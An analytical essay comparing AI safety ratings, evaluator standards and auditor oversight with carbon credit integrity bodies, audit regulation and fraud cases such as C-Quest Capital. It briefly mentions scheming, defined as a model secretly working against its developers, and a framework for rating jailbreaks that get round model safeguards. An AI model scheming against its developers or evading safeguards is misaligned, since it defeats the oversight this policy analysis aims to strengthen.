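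### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades only the safety frameworks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains its method and compares twelve frameworks with 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100 per cent for an exemplary version (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

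Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 51 per cent.

The gap was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices combined would score 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role resembling a dedicated risk officer. These are mostly organisational matters, so companies can't easily blame their low scores on immature science.

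Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute a score by pointing to a specific sentence. But they graded the promises in companies' frameworks and had no way to check whether the companies kept them, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework and changing nothing else.

### How far the AI raters agree

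Five companies appear in several of these ratings and in AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The number in brackets is each company's rank among the five.

| Company | Wang and colleagues, end of 2024 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% (2) | 35% (1) | 27% (1) | C+ (1) | C+ (1) |
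| OpenAI | 83% (1) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | C+ (2) | C (2) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | C (3) | C (3) |
| Meta | 67% (4) | 22% (3) | 5% (4) | D (5) | D+ (4) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% (5) | 3% (5) | D (4) | F (5) |

(Wang's team scored Google as a whole.)

The raters broadly agree on how the companies rank. For the three sets of ratings from 2025, the rank correlation between any two is 0.7 or 0.8, at or above the top of the range for ESG agencies. But with only five companies, two random orderings would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. The raters also aren't fully independent of one another. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks, and draws on Stein-Perlman's list of safety research. All the raters also read many of the same company documents.

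The raters disagree much more about the size of the gaps between companies. Meta's score was about two-thirds of Anthropic's at SaferAI but less than a fifth at AI Lab Watch. SaferAI looks only at the text of the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch gives weight to research and to preparations against theft and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

The choice of weights can also change how companies rank. AI Lab Watch scored OpenAI above Google DeepMind on assessing risks (32 per cent to 29) and on sharing information about them (32 to 13). Google DeepMind led on safety research (56 to 37) and planning (26 to 0), and came out ahead overall. A rater who gave most of the weight to risk assessment and information sharing would have put OpenAI ahead.

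More disclosure might not settle such disagreements. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) cites a finding that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, because each rater interpreted the additional figures differently. They disagreed more about outcomes, such as emissions, than about policies. AI raters may therefore disagree more once companies publish more test results, unless the raters first agree on what a good result is.

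### What a rater can find without permission

A rater can criticise rules that an auditor has to accept. If a framework sets its thresholds too high, a company can follow it and pass a compliance review, but SaferAI will still mark the framework down. Carbon raters did the same when they gave low grades to credits that complied with a bad methodology.

Raters can also grade companies that would never let an auditor in. The index gave failing grades to three companies that hadn't answered its survey, whereas METR has to keep good relations with the developers it evaluates. Because raters cover the whole industry at once, they help customers and legislators compare companies. The press also spreads the results, as when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments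 to pause.

An AI rater knows less about its subject than a carbon rater does. Satellites can photograph a forest whether or not the carbon project's developer cooperates. The nearest equivalent in AI is to test a model that is already on sale, as the safety benchmarks in the AI Safety Index do. These tests can contradict a company's claims about its product, but they reveal nothing about models that only its staff use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that even for products on sale, the index's scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs.

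The developer in the earlier example promised to test every model for hacking ability before its staff used it. A rater could read whatever the company published about model A, but would probably never learn that the company tested model B late or that models C and D existed. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this information.

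Raters could reduce this problem by giving more credit for audited claims. For each promise, a rater might give no points for silence, one for the company's own statement, and two for a statement that an auditor has confirmed from internal records. A developer that can't safely describe its security in public could then let an auditor inspect it and publish only the conclusion. The developer would earn full marks for controls that would score zero under a rubric based only on public documents.

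## Councils that set standards and supervise auditors

A rater that gives extra credit for audited claims must first decide which audits deserve it. Buyers of carbon credits faced a similar problem because they had no common measure for comparing standard-setters. Verra, Gold Standard and their competitors each wrote their own rules and accepted their own auditors. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market now decides which of their credits may carry a shared quality label.

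### How a credit earns the label

In September 2020, Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, launched the task force that proposed the council. He wanted the market to grow as well as improve. Derik Broekhoff, a member of the council's expert panel, said in *Can wild carbon markets be tamed?* (Ellfeldt, 2023) that a "seal of approval" would make good credits less risky to buy, which would "grease the skids for the market". The council is a non-profit, initially funded mainly by grants from philanthropic foundations, and its members come from governments, businesses and charities.

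Its standard consists of ten Core Carbon Principles. Four concern how a standard-setter runs itself: sound governance, a registry that tracks every credit, public information about projects, and independent audits. Another four concern the climate: additionality, permanence, careful measurement, and no double counting. The last two require projects to have safeguards for local people and nature and to be compatible with reaching net zero emissions.

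The council applies the principles first to the standard-setter, which it calls a crediting programme, and then to each methodology the programme uses. A credit gets the label only if both the programme and the methodology pass. An expert panel advises, a committee makes a recommendation, and the governing board decides. The council doesn't inspect individual projects, and it supervises auditors only indirectly, through the rules it expects programmes to impose on them.

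The first step can lead a programme to change its rules. According to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, the Global Carbon Council, a programme founded in Qatar, passed in 2026 after tightening its rules on confidential information, measurement uncertainty and the risk that stored carbon escapes.

In July 2024 the council rejected several methodologies for renewable energy because they did not test additionality reliably. Verra revised one of them, and the council approved the new version on condition that developers pass a stricter financial test. Suppose investors will build a wind farm only if it returns at least 10 per cent a year. A farm that would return 8 per cent without credits and 10.5 per cent with them passes, because the credits make the difference. One that would return 11 per cent anyway fails, and so does one that credits lift only from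 8 to 8.3 per cent, since it would still be too poor an investment to build. (The percentages are invented.)

Many approvals carry conditions like this. In January 2026 the board approved a Gold Standard methodology for cutting methane from rice fields, but only for projects that prove additionality through the route that looks at how common the practice already is (ICVCM, 2026). The condition addresses a failure that Transparency International U.S. describes, in which Chinese rice projects earned credits for introducing irrigation techniques already widely used there.

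### Forty approvals and twenty-five refusals

By May 2026 the council had approved 40 methodologies and refused 25. It had also accepted eleven programmes, including the one from Qatar. Its own announcement gives a total of nine, but lists ten names and omits the Qatari programme. In August, Verra (2026) reported two more approvals, for rice growing and landfill gas, bringing the number of approved methodologies to at least 42.

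The council approved about 60 per cent of the methodologies it assessed, but most approvals went to new versions of methodologies that had produced few credits. The refusals affected far more credits. In the May batch, the council refused a method of crediting places that have a lot of forest and have lost little of it. ART, the programme behind the method, had already issued 58.4 million of these credits, and none can carry the label. In the same batch, the council approved a methodology for capturing methane from coal mines. Developers had earned about 6.4 million credits under it, but the council expected few of those to meet its conditions.

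An estimated 107 million credits qualified for the label by April 2026, of which buyers had retired 44 million and 63 million were still available. These figures are rough. Three months earlier, ICVCM had put the number retired at 53 million, and the true number cannot have fallen because retirement is permanent.

The label changes developers' behaviour only if buyers pay more for credits that carry it. The council's chair, Annette Nazareth, says they do, according to *ICVCM Adds New CCP-Approved Carbon Credit Methods*. MSCI's fourfold price gap between high- and low-integrity credits doesn't measure this premium, since a credit can earn a good rating without the label.

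The premium may need to be large. Suppose a developer earns 100,000 credits for a forest project under an old methodology and sells them at $4 each, for $400,000. If the approved methodology gives the project 40 per cent fewer credits, as Calyx Global estimated for established Brazilian projects under VM0048, the developer has 60,000 to sell and must charge $6.67 each to earn the same amount. If the premium is below 67 per cent, the developer earns more by staying with the old rules for as long as its programme allows.

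### Judging the buyer's claim

Good carbon credits can still support a misleading advertisement. For example, an airline could buy a million excellent credits, make no effort to burn less fuel, and call itself a climate leader. The Integrity Council would have no grounds to object because it judges only the credits.

The Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative (VCMI), which also dates from 2021 and was backed by the British government, deals with the claims that buyers of carbon credits make. Its 2022 draft code offered companies a gold, silver or bronze label. For gold, a company had to be on track to meet its interim climate target by cutting emissions from its own operations, electricity and supply chain, and then offset all its remaining emissions. Rachel Kyte, who co-chaired the initiative's steering committee, asked Ellfeldt who would check that a company claiming the gold label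 had earned it.

People in the field have since moved closer together on how companies should use carbon credits. In *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting* (2026), Kenber of VCMI and Axelsson of Oxford Net Zero write that they used to represent opposing positions and now largely agree. Their agreement doesn't settle who checks that companies follow the rules.

AI companies could exploit the same gap. A developer might commission a careful but limited review of one model and then advertise all its products as "independently verified". A standard for evaluators can require them to state the limits of their work, but somebody else has to police the developer's advertising.

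### Two resignations over forest credits

In November 2024 the council approved three methodologies for forest protection, including VM0048, under which developers no longer calculate the baseline. Bloomberg's *Resignations at Carbon Oversight Body Raise Quality Questions* (2024) reported that two members of the expert panel, Lambert Schneider and Juerg Fuessler, left in protest the following month.

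Schneider had co-chaired the panel from 2021 to 2023. His employer, the German research institute Oeko-Institut, was a founding member of the council and had already withdrawn in September. According to its *Statement on the withdrawal from the ICVCM expert panel*, the institute feared that the council would label credits that failed the council's own criteria. Schneider believes that all three forest methodologies fail those criteria. Fuessler (2024) warned of millions of labelled credits from projects that are "non-additional, significantly over-credited, and of low permanence".

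Fuessler blamed "industry-led self-regulation" in an interview for *They quit a council to improve carbon markets. Now they’re skeptics* (Mulkern, 2024). He said it sometimes works but in most cases does not work well.

When the council approved the methodologies, it said they addressed the criticisms of older forest credits and would "usher in a new generation of high-integrity projects", Climate Home News reported. After the dissenters published their reasons, the council replied that it had followed the correct process, according to Verra, which had an obvious interest in the outcome. Verra added that only four of the panel's 26 members had disagreed.

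The four dissenters were a small minority of the 26, and a council that needed unanimity would approve very little. But following the correct process doesn't answer their main complaint, that the methodologies do not meet the criteria. The evidence on forest baselines gives that complaint some support, although Fuessler's warning about VM0048 was still untested in mid-April 2026 because Verra had issued no credits under it.

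The council's later decisions suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever the industry wants. For instance, ART's method for crediting well-preserved forests can earn the label only if ART requires evidence that past emissions significantly understate likely future emissions, and auditors must assess that evidence. Only credits issued under the revised version would qualify.

Fuessler's phrase fits the council's dependence on the industry better than its membership. Programmes don't have to apply for the label, and buyers don't have to insist on it. In 2023 Verra complained to Ellfeldt that the council might impose a "blunt, one-size-fits-all approach" that would drastically reduce the money reaching projects. If Verra, the largest programme, had stayed away, the label would have covered only a small part of the market. The council therefore had a reason to set a standard that Verra could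 meet, even if nobody on the council's board had a stake in Verra's credits.

### Who should have a vote

Transparency International U.S. considers conflicts of interest a market-wide problem because the financial arrangements between developers, auditors and programmes depend on one another, and replacing one careless auditor does not change those arrangements.

The group would bar any company with a direct financial stake in issuing or selling credits from having a board seat or vote in governing bodies. It would also forbid financial ties between programmes, developers and buyers that reward the volume of credits over their quality.

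A strict ban would exclude many of the people who understand a methodology, because they work for companies that use it. American heart specialists use a compromise when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites this rule as a model for AI evaluators. It would work equally well on a carbon council, where a forest developer could explain how a baseline is calculated and then leave the decision to others.

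Transparency International U.S. also wants the market to phase out credits issued under discredited methodologies. The Integrity Council can withhold its label from such credits but cannot phase them out. They remain valid on the registries, and a buyer looking for the lowest price can still retire them.

### Two forums for AI testing

Frontier AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Evaluators have their own body, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published its first standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* identifies Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, as the founder and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum.

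| | Integrity Council | Frontier Model Forum | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | Mainly philanthropic grants at the start | Its member companies | Philanthropy supports many of its members |
| Who decides? | A governing board, with advice from outside experts | Representatives of the member companies | Evaluators and research groups, with Transluce in the chair |
| Whom can it refuse? | Programmes and methodologies that want its label | No developer needs its approval to release a model | No evaluator needs its approval to test one |
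| What does it publish? | Its decisions and their conditions | Technical reports and testing frameworks | The standard and its checklist |

Transparency International U.S. proposes a voting rule under which none of the companies that run the Frontier Model Forum could vote in it. Such a rule matters for the Forum's newest framework, which gives assessors a way to rate jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) by how much risk they create. The first version is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". Those members sell the models that people jailbreak, so they will help decide how flaws in their own products are rated.

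The members also know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone else, and a shared scale could be an improvement if each developer now describes the same flaw differently. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which carbon raters failed to do when they gave the same Cambodian forest some of their best and worst grades. An outside panel could make the final decision on the scale and still draw on the companies' expertise.

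The AI Evaluator Forum asks much more of developers. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, after several company leaders had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and to be able to speak directly to its board. They want companies to host several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Companies could redact findings only temporarily, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also call for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

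Practice can fall far short of the letter's aims even where access is unusually deep. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The AI Evaluator Forum cannot make a company accept its conditions. It can only publish them and hope that evaluators refuse worse terms, which a small non-profit may hesitate to do if a competitor would accept them.

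### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency, and ends with a checklist. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters, and SecureBio has added principles of its own. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff also contributed to the standard. An early adopter therefore helped write it, which is a milder conflict of interest than when a carbon developer writes the methodology for its own project.

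Bak-Coleman, the standard's most detailed critic, argues that it misses conflicts of interest that scientific journals routinely cover. The checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the developer last month, or who expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

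One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist entry for simultaneous employment still read "No". METR deserves some credit for publishing the disclosures in which Bak-Coleman found the job talks. But an organization less careful about its reputation could have left them out and still answered the checklist question correctly.

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but a second gap is that it doesn't expressly bar control by a rival, which might prefer a harsh report. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing in the public announcements indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The September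 letter is broader and says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, though a minority stake might not count as ownership.

These gaps would be easy to close by adding questions to the checklist about employment, consulting and job offers over the past four years, and about control by any frontier developer.

A harder criticism concerns donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between wealthy investors in AI companies, the charities they fund, and the evaluators those charities support, with staff moving among all three. He asks how people would react to the same connections between oil companies and their evaluators. His argument is about structure and public trust, and he says it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The links weaken the usual defence that an evaluator is independent because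 it takes no money from developers, though they are not evidence that a donor has softened a finding. No checklist that an evaluator fills in about itself is likely to satisfy a sceptical outsider.

### An auditor of auditors

A separate body could check the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would both accredit and fund them, on the grounds that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other American plans, from state and federal bills to industry schemes. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

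The model for an "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Before 2002, American accountants largely policed themselves. The big firms reviewed one another's work, and a separate board oversaw the reviews but could not punish anyone.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Weeks after the collapse, the rival firm Deloitte completed a routine review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. In June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted misstating $3.8 billion in expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month, with no votes against it in the Senate and three in the House.

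The Act created the board and gave it powers that the old system lacked. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can demand their working papers, fine them, and bar firms or individuals from the business. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so no audit firm can cut its budget in retaliation for a harsh inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants.

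The board publishes its inspection reports, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives the firm a reason to improve quickly, and the public still learns about the individual audits that went wrong. An AI scheme might copy this exception.

Legal powers have not made financial audits reliable. The board found that in about 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but these failures still occurred at experienced firms working to detailed rules.

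Nearly all of the board's powers depend on the law that created it. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must be audited by a registered firm, so a firm that loses its registration loses that line of business. A voluntary AI board could remove a lenient evaluator from its list, but developers could keep hiring that evaluator.

The earlier inequality for auditors shows what this does to the incentive to approve a false claim. Suppose the business an honest auditor would lose is worth $200,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. If the auditor would lose its licence and $5 million with it, the expected loss is $500,000, so it reports honestly. If it would lose only a voluntary accreditation that a fifth of its clients care about, the loss is $1 million and the expected loss $100,000, so it approves the claim. (These figures are invented.)

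A voluntary board could get some of this power from contracts. Developers could agree for five years to hire only accredited evaluators, to let the board read the evaluators' working papers, and to pay their share of the board's costs even if they disliked its findings. A court could then enforce the agreement like any other contract. The clearinghouse could also stop funding a careless evaluator. But somebody would have to persuade the developers to sign, and each could leave when its term ended, most likely if the board had just found something wrong.

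The EU's AI Office is working on the same questions under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop the office held on the qualifications and independence of people who test the most capable general-purpose models. If the office adopts a definition of a qualified independent evaluator under the Act, that definition could decide whose evaluations count towards a company's legal duties. A voluntary board could apply the same definition to promises that go beyond the law. Evaluators would then have a commercial reason to meet it even if no developer had agreed to hire only accredited firms.

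## What happens after a bad finding

An auditor's damning report has no consequences for a company until somebody acts on it. If no regulator enforces the promise, that somebody has to be a customer, an insurer, an investor, an employee, a journalist, or a prosecutor who can prove that the company lied. The carbon market faced a large test of this in January 2023, when the Guardian, Die Zeit and the investigative group SourceMaterial alleged that more than 90 per cent of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless.

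### The carbon market after January 2023

The value of reported trades in the voluntary carbon market fell to $723 million in 2023, about $1.1 billion less than the year before, according to Forest Trends' *The Voluntary Carbon Market Contracted in 2023* (2024). The value of trades in REDD+ forest credits fell 62 per cent. The commodities site Czapp reports that the market shrank again in 2024, to a quarter of its 2021 record.

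| Year | Value of reported trades | Credits traded | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.1 billion | about 500 million | about $4 |
| 2022 | about $1.8 billion | about 250 million | about $7 |
| 2023 | $723 million | 112 million | $6.53 |
| 2024 | $535 million | 84 million | about $6 |

(Some of the figures for 2021 and 2022 are calculations from the changes reported in later years.)

The January article can't explain all of this, because the number of credits traded had already halved in 2022, while higher prices supported the total value. Czapp also blames high energy prices after the invasion of Ukraine and political opposition to climate policy. Market participants told Forest Trends that buyers bought less in 2023 mainly because of bad press and because they were waiting for guidance from the new integrity bodies. The attempt to repair the market therefore also slowed it for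 a while.

*An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) tried to separate the effect of the article from these trends. It fitted one trend to the months before January 2023 and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them. The average price dropped by about $2.10 a credit, from a trend approaching $10, and retirements dropped by about 60 million credits a year, from about 250 million. The price estimate is only just statistically significant, and many of the prices come from a data company's model because traders keep their deals private.

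Sellers the journalists had not accused lost money too. Forest credits fell by about 37 per cent and Verra's by 38 per cent, but credits from ACR, an American registry, fell by about 45 per cent, and energy efficiency credits by more than half. Panizza and colleagues emphasise that the damage was concentrated among the credits the journalists had criticised, but their own estimates only partly support this. If buyers can't tell good credits from bad ones, a scandal also hurts honest sellers, much as an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of the others.

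### Did buyers trade up or leave?

Trading in carbon credits collapsed, but companies' use of them barely fell, from 188 million credits retired in 2023 to 182 million in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from Forest Trends' *Benchmark Report Finds the Voluntary Carbon Market in Transition* (2025). Resellers and speculators therefore probably pulled back more than the companies that use credits for their climate claims.

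Some of those companies did move to better credits. Sylvera's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* reports that 31 per cent of credits retired in 2025 were rated BBB or higher, up from 25 per cent in 2024. Total retirements fell from about 176 million to 168 million, so retirements of higher-rated credits rose by about 8 million while the rest fell by about 16 million. These totals don't show what individual buyers did, but they are consistent with some switching to better credits and others leaving the market. The price of landfill gas credits also rose by 35 per cent between the first and second halves of 2024, after the Integrity Council approved them.

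Sylvera sells ratings, so it benefits if people believe that buyers care about quality. But according to its own figures, nearly a quarter of the credits retired or cancelled in 2025 went to compliance programmes, such as the international aviation scheme CORSIA, which accept only certain credits. Part of the improvement in the voluntary market therefore came from buyers who had to meet those programmes' rules.

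Holder (2026) reports in *Carbon credit prices continue to rise, even as retirements fall* that prices kept rising in 2026 while retirements fell. Plenty of poor credits remain available. By 2025 developers had accumulated about 3.5 billion unretired credits. The We Mean Business Coalition's *Demand for low-quality offsets by major companies undermines climate integrity* summarises a study of the twenty companies that retired the most credits between 2020 and 2023. The study judged 87 per cent of their credits unlikely to represent additional reductions, although these were large companies that could have afforded to check.

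Companies that stopped retiring carbon credits after the scandal may have done more for the climate than those that continued. Panizza and colleagues found that the firms that stopped cut emissions from their own operations by about 19 per cent more. A second method, meant to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to stop, gives nearly 60 per cent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Firms that only bought fewer credits showed no significant change, and neither did total emissions once the researchers included suppliers, customers and purchased energy. Still, the result suggests that credits had let some companies put off cuts they were able to make. A bad finding can help even when it drives companies out of a voluntary scheme, provided they replace the scheme with real action.

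### C-Quest Capital

C-Quest Capital earned carbon credits by installing efficient cookstoves in Africa and South-East Asia. Its income depended on surveys of how much fuel households saved and how many stoves still worked. In October 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused two former C-Quest executives of falsifying those surveys (*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*).

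According to the indictment, surveys from Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed only about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Kenneth Newcombe, the chief executive, called this "a disaster for us". Tridip Goswami, who ran the carbon accounting team, eventually wrote that the only option left was to "revise" the results. The two men and Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, allegedly agreed on better numbers and recruited an outsider to fill in survey forms to match.

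The prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working. Random sampling does not protect against this, because all the stoves in a repaired sample appear to work, no matter how many others are broken.

The fraud came to light because the company reported it, before prosecutors or the public knew. The company also cooperated, dismissed those involved and cancelled the excess credits, and in return prosecutors did not charge it. The American commodity futures regulator, the CFTC (2024), brought its first fraud cases over voluntary carbon credits on the same day, settling with the company and Steele and suing Newcombe.

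Steele pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and agreed to cooperate. The charges against Newcombe and Goswami remain allegations. In December 2024 a judge postponed their trial because Newcombe needed cancer treatment, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case, Quantum Commodity Intelligence reported in *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025). The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* gives the status as "Indictment unsealed" and lists no verdict.

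No law required C-Quest to hand out stoves, and it could stop at any time, but once it sold credits based on survey data, ordinary fraud law applied to that data. The same should hold for a frontier developer. It may be free not to run a test, but it takes a serious legal risk if it tells investors or customers that a model passed a test nobody ran.

Fraud law, however, covers only provable lies. Kariba received three times as many excess credits as C-Quest, but under an approved methodology, and Verra could only ask for replacements. A prosecutor has a case with emails about "revising" a survey, but probably not with an over-optimistic forecast of deforestation or a promise that a company's safeguards will be "adequate". The threat of prosecution therefore gives companies a reason to be honest about facts, but also another reason to keep their promises vague.

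### Why customers may not care

A company that buys a worthless carbon credit suffers no more from the extra carbon dioxide than anyone else does. It loses only if somebody exposes the credit. That fits Kim and colleagues' finding that companies under little scrutiny use more poor-quality credits.

AI customers are in a similar position with respect to catastrophic risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models do the same work, but one costs a business $50,000 a year less and adds a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the business would bear a millionth of it, its own expected loss is $10, so it buys the cheaper model. A hundred businesses that make this choice save $5 million between them and expose everyone else to twice that in expected losses. Economists call a cost imposed on others an externality. Better information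 wouldn't change the customers' decision, because they have already calculated their own expected losses correctly.

Customers push hard on the risks they bear themselves. When businesses worried in 2023 that AI-written text and code might infringe copyright, Microsoft and then OpenAI promised to cover legal costs for paying customers. Developers also obtain information security certificates, which reassure customers about their own data. But no large customer is publicly known to have left Google over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or OpenAI over the missing one for GPT-4.1.

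### Insurers and investors

Insurers could charge careless developers more, but for now some would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to send an auditor to measure it. Exclusions might eventually frighten customers into asking developers for better evidence, but this pressure would again mainly address harm to the customers themselves.

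Investors can react quickly when a bad finding threatens a company's reputation. *Do Investors Care about the Rainforest?*, by Allen, Behr and colleagues, covers 781 listed companies and more than 3,000 retirements of forest credits. Before 2023, share prices on average hardly moved when a company retired these credits. After the Guardian's article, share prices fell significantly when a company retired them, unless the credits also carried a certificate for benefits to wildlife and local communities. Some companies then switched to certified credits.

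This is good evidence that a label can protect a company, but weaker evidence that investors know what the label means. The journalists had attacked the carbon accounting, but the certificate's distinctive requirements concern biodiversity and communities. A credit could help wildlife and still rest on an inflated baseline. An AI company might similarly calm its investors by answering a finding about untested models with a certificate for data security.

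OpenAI's investors have tolerated at least one apparent breach of a safety promise. In July 2023 the company said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. In October 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. They may have disliked the broken promise, but evidently cared more about the company's growth.

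Listing documents give investors stronger legal recourse, because a company that sells shares to the public must describe its material risks and can be sued over false statements. The C-Quest indictment includes securities charges for a similar reason, since an investor had relied on the company's credit figures when it agreed to invest up to $250 million. But lawyers who draft listing documents protect a company mainly by warning that things may go wrong. A warning such as "our safeguards may fail to prevent misuse" protects a developer from shareholder lawsuits without committing it to any safeguard. Securities law also compensates shareholders for their losses, not the victims of an accident.

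### Government buyers

A government has reason to care about harm to everyone, so its purchasing could make up for private buyers' indifference. It could refuse to buy from any developer without a published framework and a recent audit. The Pentagon has not used its purchasing this way. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, when xAI was two months late with the finished framework it had promised and its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages the week before. The following year the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to military use.

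These decisions had other motives, including military need and a wish for several suppliers. Even so, the most powerful customer in the market has so far penalised a company for keeping a restriction and rewarded one that had missed its own deadline. Procurement can strongly influence companies, but safety advocates can't assume that buyers want what the pledges promise.

### Staff and journalists

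Employees are often the first to know about a breach, and frontier developers compete for the best of them. Google's staff won a pledge against AI weapons in 2018 by protesting, though the company dropped it in 2025. Staff can also push in the opposite direction. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Many employees held shares whose value depended on the company's success, though loyalty and distrust of the board's reasons probably mattered too.

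Press coverage has worked best when the company could easily fix the problem. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking their vested shares. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the agreements. This made future exposure more likely because former staff could now speak. But OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause. After reports that same month about the missing computing power, it did not restore the research team.

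### Laws that apply to voluntary promises

American consumer law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long applied it to companies' voluntary promises. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. The settlement put the company under a binding order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A first deception usually leads to an order, and the large fine comes only if the company breaks it.

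A deceptive statement must also be material, which means likely to affect what a consumer does. This creates a gap for AI safety, because if customers don't care about risks to other people, a developer could argue that a false statement about its biological weapons tests never influenced a purchase. That argument might fail, since the Commission presumes that express claims are material.

In carbon markets, this kind of law has affected buyers more than sellers. Delta Air Lines faced a lawsuit for calling itself the "world's first carbon neutral airline" based on carbon credits. Holder (2026), in *IETA*, reports that a trade body now wants governments to offer a "safe harbour" that would better protect companies from litigation when they buy high-quality credits. This would reward careful buyers, who now run some legal risk by making any claim. It would also make the definition of "high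 quality" far more valuable and put more pressure on whoever writes it.

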